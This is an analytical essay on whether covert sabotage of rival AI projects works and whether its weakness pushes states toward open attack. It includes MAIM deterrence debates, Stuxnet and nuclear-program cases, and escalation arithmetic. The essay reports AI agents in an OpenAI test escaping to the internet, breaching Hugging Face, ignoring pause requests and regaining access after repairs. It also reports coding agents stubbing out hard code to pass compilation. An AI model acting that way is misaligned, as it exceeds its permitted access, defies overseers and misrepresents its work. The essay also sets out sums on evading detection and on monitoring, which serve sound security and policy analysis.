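Schneier, a security expert, writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis." Such accidents also give a saboteur a new cover story, since a state could blame a deliberate attack on a test that got out of hand. A victim could likewise mistake a real accident for sabotage.

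Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion within days. OpenAI took longer. Agents there first gained unauthorized internet access on May 26, 54 days before the alert of July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

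The agents were in some ways like insiders, because OpenAI had put them on its own network and expected them to be active there. That may be the most useful parallel for covert sabotage. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented the intrusion, but the independent reviewers from METR and Redwood Research did not examine that question. Their evidence came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, so the account of what OpenAI missed before then comes mostly from OpenAI.

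### Numbers against secrecy

Running many attacks at once improves the odds that at least one works. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, as GPT-5.5 did on AISI's first network, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 percent. But the risk of exposure also grows, and at 10 percent per attempt it reaches 41 percent over five attempts. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent, and five copies are somewhat less likely to succeed than five separate teams.

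The July agents were numerous but hard to control. On July 4 their traffic overloaded an internal OpenAI service they were using to communicate, and the outage alerted the security team. Some agents got in the way of others and ignored requests to pause. Many had already found the answers they needed and kept attacking because they wrongly thought the scoring would reject those answers. A saboteur needs an operation that does limited damage and stops on command, as Stuxnet's makers tried to ensure, but this swarm could do neither.

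Models that stay within their instructions may fix this. In simulated tests without cyber safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. A model like Astra is safer for its developer, but it would also be useful to a covert operator who had access to its full abilities and could give it harmful instructions.

### How fast the damaged systems came back

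By July 16, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It was still replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI agents analyzed the attacker's log in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A leading AI developer has its own models and would not face that obstacle.

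It may not always be possible to analyze the log quickly. AI attackers can unintentionally produce large amounts of false evidence, according to a note from the security training organization SANS, whose writer also co-wrote an industry review of the incident. The note recommends rebuilding from copies known to be good instead of reconstructing the attacker's path. That works for software with a trusted original, but a company that suspects its checkpoints were tampered with has no such original unless it knows when the tampering began.

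Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, so the direct delay to its work was small. OpenAI lost more time to the training pauses that followed. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had already accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity".

OpenAI's earlier repair is less encouraging for defenders. The service that failed on July 4 was running again by July 8, after staff removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt it. That same day, the agents used another route to regain internet access and set up a new message board. By July 13 they had broken into the service again. In the formula for repeated attacks, k was close to 1, because OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about without realizing that the agents were cooperating.

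AI can also replace software outright. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and its developers had struggled with crashes and memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code to a different programming language in May 2026. About 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did the work in 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed anything else. On that estimate, the agents were about 33 times as fast in calendar time.

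Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun, and nobody can check his estimate of the human time. But Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its coding agent, on June 17, about five weeks after Sumner merged it. Willison (2026) found that version's number in his own copy of Claude Code in July.

The port could go this fast partly because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could see when they were wrong. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult parts with empty placeholders, and he had to instruct separate reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The finished port introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and went through 11 rounds of security review. A training system has no equally good test, because nobody knows in advance exactly how capable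 the model should be.

### Why a tailored tool goes out of date

A covert tool built for one target has to match the target's equipment and software when the tool is ready, as Stuxnet's first version had to match the cascades at Natanz. AI companies change their equipment and software much faster than Natanz did. Meta filled its Prometheus site with chips in about four months, and Anthropic replaced the software underneath Claude Code within seven weeks of starting the rewrite.

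AI can shorten the preparation, but not all of it. Let W be the months of analysis and programming, s the factor by which AI speeds them up, and F the months that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for access or testing on real hardware:

preparation time P = W ÷ s + F

Suppose something the tool depends on changes at random intervals averaging c months. The chance that nothing has changed by the time the tool is ready is e^(−P/c), where e is about 2.718. The next table assumes W = 18 and F = 6, which add up to two years without AI.

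| AI speed-up | Preparation | Still fits, c = 12 months | c = 6 months | c = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 10-fold | 7.8 months | 52% | 27% | 7% |
| 100-fold | 6.2 months | 60% | 36% | 13% |

A tenfold speed-up makes a tailored tool far more practical, but going from tenfold to a hundredfold adds little, because the six fixed months (F) then make up most of the total time. Cutting F from six months to one would help more. With a tenfold speed-up and a target that changes every six months, it would raise the attacker's chance from 27 percent to 63 percent. If the target uses AI to double its rate of change, the 27 percent falls to 7 percent, still above the 2 percent without AI on either side.

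The July agents hardly needed a tailored tool. When OpenAI rebuilt its service, they found another way in. An attacker whose agent can adapt on site needs less preparation, and the target gains less protection by changing its systems. But these agents were already on the network, could fail many times, and were not trying to cause a particular kind of damage. An operator who wanted a training run to produce a slightly worse model would have to know how that run worked, and a failed attempt could reveal the operation.

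### What the balance depends on

The target and the attacker may search the same software for the same flaws. If the target has already fixed a share f of the flaws an attacker could find, and the attacker independently finds m of them, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − f^m. With m = 20, that chance is 88 percent if f = 0.9 and 18 percent if f = 0.99. An AI company would therefore get most of the benefit only after fixing nearly all of its flaws.

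The leading company has an advantage here because it can read its own code and has the strongest model. If a rival's models trail by seven months in hacking, as they do generally, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the leader's horizon is 2.8 times as long. The leader loses this advantage if the rival steals its model or gets around the model's restrictions. Some disallowed requests still got through in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, where Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. When the leader is the saboteur, it has the better attacking model and the weaker target. AI therefore seems likely to help a leader that wants to hold a laggard back more than a laggard that wants to catch up.

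OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match the abilities behind the July intrusion soon. That would give states without leading AI companies access to those abilities. The defenses that matter most may still be ordinary ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy of the July attack were new, and that familiar measures still work, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and limiting what each account can do. Whether companies apply these measures depends on managers as much as on AI. OpenAI, for example, had a warning in May and did not act on it in time.

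Repair will also remain slow wherever software controls physical equipment. Agents can rewrite a cooling system's control program in days, but they can't shorten the long wait for a new power transformer.

Staying hidden is the least measured ability. Most public tests measure whether a model completes an attack, but a covert operator must also avoid detection. AISI is adding active defenses to its simulated networks. Results from those would be better evidence on covert sabotage than its current scores, which come from networks that nobody was monitoring.

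## Whether weak covert means push states toward open attack

A government that can delay a rival's AI project by only a few days or weeks in secret may decide to use force openly instead. Some strategists worry that weak covert means would have exactly this effect. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Covert means buy too little time to matter.
2. The government believes that the rival's AI lead threatens its survival.
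3. No other option, such as stealing the model or negotiating, would remove the threat.
4. An open attack would buy enough time at a price the government will accept.
5. The government therefore attacks openly.

The conclusion depends on step 4, which is easy to overlook. The first four steps must also all be true of the same government at the same time.

### Who expects escalation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect events to reach step 5, because they think quieter sabotage should work. But they also expect states to disable a dangerous project by some means, so if the quiet methods fail, only the upper rungs of the MAIM ladder are left.

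In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become much harder to sabotage as security budgets grow, AI systems fix large numbers of software flaws, and better surveillance makes covert work harder. If cyberattacks and other sabotage both stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". In their example, a rival hides its AI work, and a state wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced system. The state then considers firing missiles at it and risking nuclear war. They add that the danger arises even if only some adversaries can't carry out sabotage, or can't do enough damage to the project they fear.

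Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM but accept part of this argument. They write that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing rivals' best models. They argue that any race to superintelligence creates that danger, with or without MAIM.

A rough comparison helps to show how strong the push would be. Suppose that a leader thinks there is a chance q that the rival's project will end in domination, and regards domination as exactly as bad as a major war. Covert action and open attack each remove some share of the danger. An open attack is then worthwhile only if

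q × (share removed by open attack − share removed by covert action) > extra risk of major war

The next table uses q = 20 percent. All the inputs are assumed.

| Rival's project | Covert action removes | Open attack removes | Extra war risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security, few sites | 10% | 30% | Up to 4% |
| Very strong security, few sites | 0% | 30% | Up to 6% |
| Ordinary security, many sites | 5% | 15% | Up to 2% |

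Losing the covert option makes open attack more attractive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, but only a leader who puts the war risk between 4 and 6 percent would change course. The effect also depends on why covert action is weak. Strong computer security stops hackers but not missiles, whereas spreading compute over many sites weakens both covert and open attack, so the leader has less reason to attack openly than before. The leader's fear matters more than the loss of the covert option or the reason for it. Raising q from 20 to 50 percent multiplies every figure in the last column by two and a half.

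### Stuxnet and the Israeli air strike

Stuxnet is the best-known case of covert action used in place of an open attack. In 2008 Israel asked the Bush administration for bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq to reach Natanz. David Sanger of the New York Times reported the following January that Bush had deflected the request and told the Israelis about new covert action against Iran's program. In his 2012 account of the worm, Sanger wrote that the Americans involved Israel because it had technical skill and good intelligence about Natanz, and because they wanted to dissuade it from bombing Iran. Officials told him that the Israelis would believe the sabotage was working only if they took part in every aspect of it.

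The operation was therefore meant to delay an Israeli strike as well as Iran's centrifuges. Whether it delayed a strike depended more on what Israeli leaders believed about the damage than on the damage itself. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, said that Iran had been set back by years. A few months later he publicly called the idea of bombing its reactors stupid. A long delay supported his case against a strike, which is another reason to treat his estimate with care.

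Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, about 15 years after the worm broke its last centrifuges. The worm probably explains only a little of that delay. In recordings that an Israeli television channel broadcast in 2015, former defense minister Ehud Barak said that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, 2011 and 2012. By his account, the military chief said in 2010 that the forces weren't ready, two ministers balked in 2011, and a joint exercise with the United States got in the way in 2012. So the prime minister and defense minister still wanted an air strike just after the worm had damaged the centrifuges. The belief that Iran had lost time may have made their colleagues more cautious, but American opposition, tighter sanctions and later the 2015 nuclear agreement also gave Israel reasons to wait.

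The failure of covert means also does not easily explain the timing of the 2025 attack, because that failure had been plain for years. Israel's opportunity to attack was more recent. Its aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defense in October 2024, and it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had long helped protect Iran. Israel also justified the attack by citing Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran began enriching to that level days after the Natanz power failure of April 2021, which most observers regard as Israeli sabotage. Covert action may thus have helped postpone the air strikes and later helped give Israel a reason for them.

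Postponing a strike can still be worthwhile. The years without a strike on Iran gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 agreement, which limited the country's enrichment until the United States withdrew in 2018. Covert degradation might delay an AI project by only a few weeks, which would not be long enough to negotiate a similar agreement.

### What happened in other cases

Across five nuclear programs, states whose sabotage failed did not consistently go on to bomb, which suggests that weak covert means do not reliably lead to open attack.

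| Program | Covert action | Open attack | Could the target hit back hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Considered | None | Yes |
| Iraq, 1979–81 | Explosions in France | By Israel, 26 months later | No |
| Syria, 2007 | No known sabotage | By Israel | To some extent |
| North Korea, about 2010 | Reported attempt failed | None | Yes |
| Iran, 2007–25 | Many operations | By Israel and the United States | Less after 2024 |

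Iraq fits the argument best. The explosions in France delayed the Osirak reactor only briefly, Israeli diplomacy failed to stop France from supplying it, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin described an Iraqi bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. But a state can also go straight to an open attack, as Israel did when it bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007. Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018, which let the Syrian government avoid retaliating without losing face.

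North Korea is the clearest counterexample. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a worm like Stuxnet on the North's nuclear program around the time of the Iranian operation, but couldn't reach the machines that ran it. No air strike followed. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons, and its artillery could shell Seoul.

In 1964 American officials studied ways to stop China's first nuclear test, including air strikes and parachuting in saboteurs from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, estimated that an attack would put China's nuclear plants out of action for perhaps four or five years at best. He did not think a Chinese bomb would be dangerous enough to justify the political and military risks of attacking. In September President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China held its test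 the next month. In this case, steps 2 and 4 both failed.

These are selected cases, but they suggest that a target's ability to retaliate matters more than whether sabotage has worked. In this respect, the United States and China are more like North Korea than Iraq, since each could do the other enormous damage. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a rival's superintelligence would be a much greater danger than a rival's bomb, so leaders would run greater risks to stop it. The argument would then depend mainly on step 2.

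### Would leaders see a threat to survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A country that achieved it might pull far ahead within months, invent weapons that neutralize other countries' nuclear forces and then dominate everyone else. They write that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Loss of control over the AI would also threaten the developer's own allies. They think intelligence analysts already understand this and are paid to prepare for it.

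Wildeford and Delaney think leaders may not be sure enough to act. They argue that progress from 2022 to 2025 was steady, with China only about six months behind, and that military commands could protect their nuclear forces from AI-enabled attack. A government might also fail to recognize a decisive advance, or believe in superintelligence in theory but not firmly enough to risk a war. The commenter who defends MAIM replied that the size of the capability gap matters more than the length of the lead in months. If progress sped up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap, and trying to start a recursion would look like a bid for dominance.

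*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, has since questioned the link between AI and dominance. It argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide range of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. And if AGI arrives gradually, or out of sight, leaders will have no obvious moment to decide.

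*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, similarly cautions that an AGI might identify a commander's best available gamble in war, but it would still be a gamble. An AGI would be most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyberspace, yet no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even during the war in Ukraine. That record comes from human attackers, so it is only modest evidence of what much more capable AI could do.

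Leaders still might not stay calm, and a false belief that a rival is about to dominate could lead to war as easily as a true one. But the belief has to be strong, because in the earlier comparison, a leader who puts the chance of domination at 5 percent would accept an extra war risk of at most 1.5 percent, even with no covert option.

### The dispute over MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct MAIM as a bargain in which both sides hold back, because China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. They doubt that this bargain would work the way nuclear deterrence does. A missile launch crosses a clear line, early-warning systems can detect it, and the victim knows who launched it and can almost certainly strike back. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, and an attack on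 it may fail or be hard to attribute.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that under MAIM a state sabotages a threatening project before it succeeds, so MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. It doesn't rely on attribution either, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. The closer parallel, they say, is American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts. But the United States had already moved from sabotage to bombing when they wrote this in September 2025, so their parallel is a case of escalation.

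Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution is right for delay, since a corrupted training run is just as slow whoever corrupted it. But they also want sabotage to send a message. They write that, if other communication fails, early escalations can show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival would learn little from an anonymous attack about whose line it had crossed or what would make the attacks stop. The sponsor could preserve some secrecy by admitting its role privately to the rival's government and denying it in public, but it would then lose the protection from retaliation that made covert action attractive.

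Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different objection. A developer that stops its project loses the project, and a developer that carries on and suffers sabotage loses it too, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose the project is worth G if it succeeds, the chance that rivals disable it is s, and an attack also inflicts an extra penalty P. The developer carries on as long as

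(1 − s) × G > s × P

Suppose a rival gains G if its AI project succeeds and suffers a penalty P if sabotage stops it. If P is zero, the rival always carries on unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, a penalty of one-ninth of G is enough to deter the rival. If it works one time in ten, the penalty has to be nine times G. Weak sabotage therefore deters only with a heavy punishment behind it, and covert action can't openly punish anyone. A state that only wants to delay its rival can accept this, but a state that insists on deterrence has to escalate or turn to sanctions.

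Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps are, but the top of the MAIM ladder is physical attack and broader hostilities. On this account, the ladder makes escalation more orderly and perhaps rarer, but still possible.

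Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to David Abecassis, who they say argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. They describe another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, as worrying that states can't observe each other's AI work well and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Both concerns are more serious for covert action than for open attack, because a tailored sabotage tool takes months to prepare and can go out of date, whereas missiles are ready at short notice and data centers don't move. A leader surprised by a rival's breakthrough might therefore turn to missiles because nothing else was ready, whether or not sabotage would have worked.

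The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from American nuclear policy. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review left open the option of a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might not dare to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as proof that a vague threat can deter, because nobody has taken down the American power grid. If they are right about the grid, the same vague threat should protect American data centers, which weakens MAIM as a check on the United States. The threat should deter a missile strike even more strongly than it deters a cyberattack that might never be traced.

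### The CNAS report

The debate moved from essays about deterrence to a list of options for Washington in August 2026, with *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It describes each country's options as both pursue AGI, one comes close, one gets it, and finally both have it.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's options for the country that is behind, which include trying to sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation.

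Stokes's recommendations do not include bombing, although TechRadar's headline makes it sound like one. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first, to set up diplomatic channels about AI with China and allies, and to run an exercise that tests when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese project. Listing bombs last among the options is also not a prediction that a government would try the others and then turn to bombing.

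Chinese state media still treated the list as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the idea could become official policy, because CNAS has close ties to the American government. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt until states accept sabotage of a superintelligence project as self-defense. The editorial shows no sign of such a change, though one newspaper editorial doesn't settle Beijing's policy. The taboo against missile attacks on data centers has weakened, however. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world regarded such attacks as unacceptable, and within a year Iran had hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project.

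War games could test the escalation argument more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND series called Day After AGI, in which participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of a future transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, deals with a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent or some other source. Participants stressed that they needed to identify the attacker quickly to choose the right response. Many thought current US capabilities were insufficient and wanted the country to build resilience before a crisis.

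This suggests that uncertainty about the attacker can delay retaliation, which favors a covert saboteur. It is weak evidence about whether a saboteur would turn to missiles after its own operation failed, because the players took the victim's role. The exercise that Stokes recommends would test this more directly, especially if the players first watched a covert campaign fail.

### How much time an open attack would buy

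Step 4 depends on the assumption that an open attack would cause a much longer delay than covert action. The record from nuclear programs is disputed. Estimates of the Osirak raid's effect range from speeding up Iraq's program to delaying it by 15 years, and American intelligence estimated that the 2025 strikes delayed an Iranian bomb by three to nine months.

For an AI company, the earlier estimate for the loss of one campus extends easily to larger losses. On the same assumptions, with compute growing fourfold a year, destroying a share x of it causes a delay of

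x ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.72x years

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9 weeks |
| 50% | 19 weeks |
| 90% | 34 weeks |

Destroying nine-tenths of the leader's compute, far more than a saboteur could pass off as bad luck, would delay it by little more than its seven-month lead. Rival companies in the same country would be unaffected unless the attacker hit them too, and the government could give the victim some of the country's surviving compute. To delay AI development by years, the attacker would have to wage what amounts to a war, destroying new sites as they opened or stopping the fabs that supply their chips.

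If a single wave of strikes delays the project too little, the same argument for escalation can be made for a second wave, and then for a wider war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months after the strikes of June 2025, though for several reasons besides its nuclear program. A leader who foresees this has less reason to launch the first strike, because more strikes would have to follow.

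An open attack also shows the victim who its enemy is. Competing companies might then combine their chips and staff under government direction, and a public worried about AI might rally behind the project. Covert degradation is less likely to have these effects, at least until someone exposes it.

### Theft and racing

Stealing the model is the most obvious alternative. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Their commenter counts theft as a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also easier to hide than damage, since the owner may not notice it.

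But stealing a rival's AI only helps a state whose fear is that the rival will dominate it. A state that fears its rival will lose control of an AI gains nothing by running a copy of that AI. The thief also needs enough chips to use the model, which is why theft would help China much more than Russia. Since theft and sabotage both get harder as security improves, a country with a weak AI industry could lose both options at about the same time. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about preventive war applies best to such a country.

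Both leading countries already have the option of racing, and *Against racing to AGI* argues against it with a table of payoffs. In the version advocates of racing have in mind, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that winning is less valuable and a race more dangerous, so they reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for both racing to 1.

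Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that with the new numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, but if the rival races, racing still yields 1 instead of 0, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race. Their case therefore depends on another of their claims, that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. Let p be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and p′ the chance if it doesn't. The expected payoffs are 3 − 2p for racing and 3 − 3p′ for holding back, so holding back is better only if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but some reduction is necessary under any numbers that rank the outcomes the same way.

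### Bargaining

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China in a similar way and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The outcome depends on the modeler's choice of payoffs, and nobody knows how Chinese or American leaders would rank them. Root's result still suggests that a shared fear of AI itself could make bargaining easier.

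Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage helps bring about such a bargain. They argue that a wary government would accept a voluntary halt only if it could detect and stop violations. They favor checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want verification, backed by enforcement such as severe economic sanctions, but admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement about AGI. They point out that rivals also cooperated during the Cold War.

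Secret sabotage makes a plan that depends on inspections harder to carry out. Inspectors who enter a data center learn how it works, so a host that suspects their government of corrupting its training runs will want to keep them out. Iran accused the IAEA of helping its enemies find targets and cut back inspectors' access after attacks on its nuclear sites. A government that hopes to negotiate therefore has reason not to use sabotage, even when it would delay a rival's project by a few weeks.

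CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Wildeford and Delaney warn that domestic politics may limit what such talks can achieve, because an American president who slowed AI development under a Chinese threat would look weak.

### Restraint, resilience and the Rideout strategy

Two proposals from outside the MAIM camp aim to reduce the fear in step 2 rather than find a better weapon. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that MAIM began a necessary debate, but rejects threats of preventive war in favor of "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience". A country can build resilience alone, but restraint and assurance need the rival's cooperation, or at least its trust.

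Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies most heavily on resilience, both in the AI ecosystem and against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. Because an enemy could not find and destroy all of a country's submarines, that country could still retaliate after a first strike, so it had less reason to shoot first in a crisis. Similar resilience in AI would let a country fall behind for a while without facing disaster.

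The two kinds of resilience in this strategy could have opposite effects on a frightened rival. If the United States protects its data centers against sabotage, an open attack becomes China's main remaining way to stop an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some protection because a rival could see it as a drastic escalation. But AI companies need much of the same protection against criminals, spies and their own runaway agents, and it would be hard to persuade them to do without it.

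Protecting a country's weapons and infrastructure against a rival's AI has the opposite effect, because it lowers that country's q. In the earlier comparison, a leader who had a covert option and saw a 20 percent chance of domination would accept an extra war risk of up to 4 percent. If the leader lost the covert option but better defenses halved the chance of domination to 10 percent, the limit would fall to 3 percent. So well-protected American data centers need not make a Chinese strike more likely if China is also confident in its own nuclear forces. The United States has less influence over China's confidence than over its own security, but it could avoid building weapons that threaten those forces.
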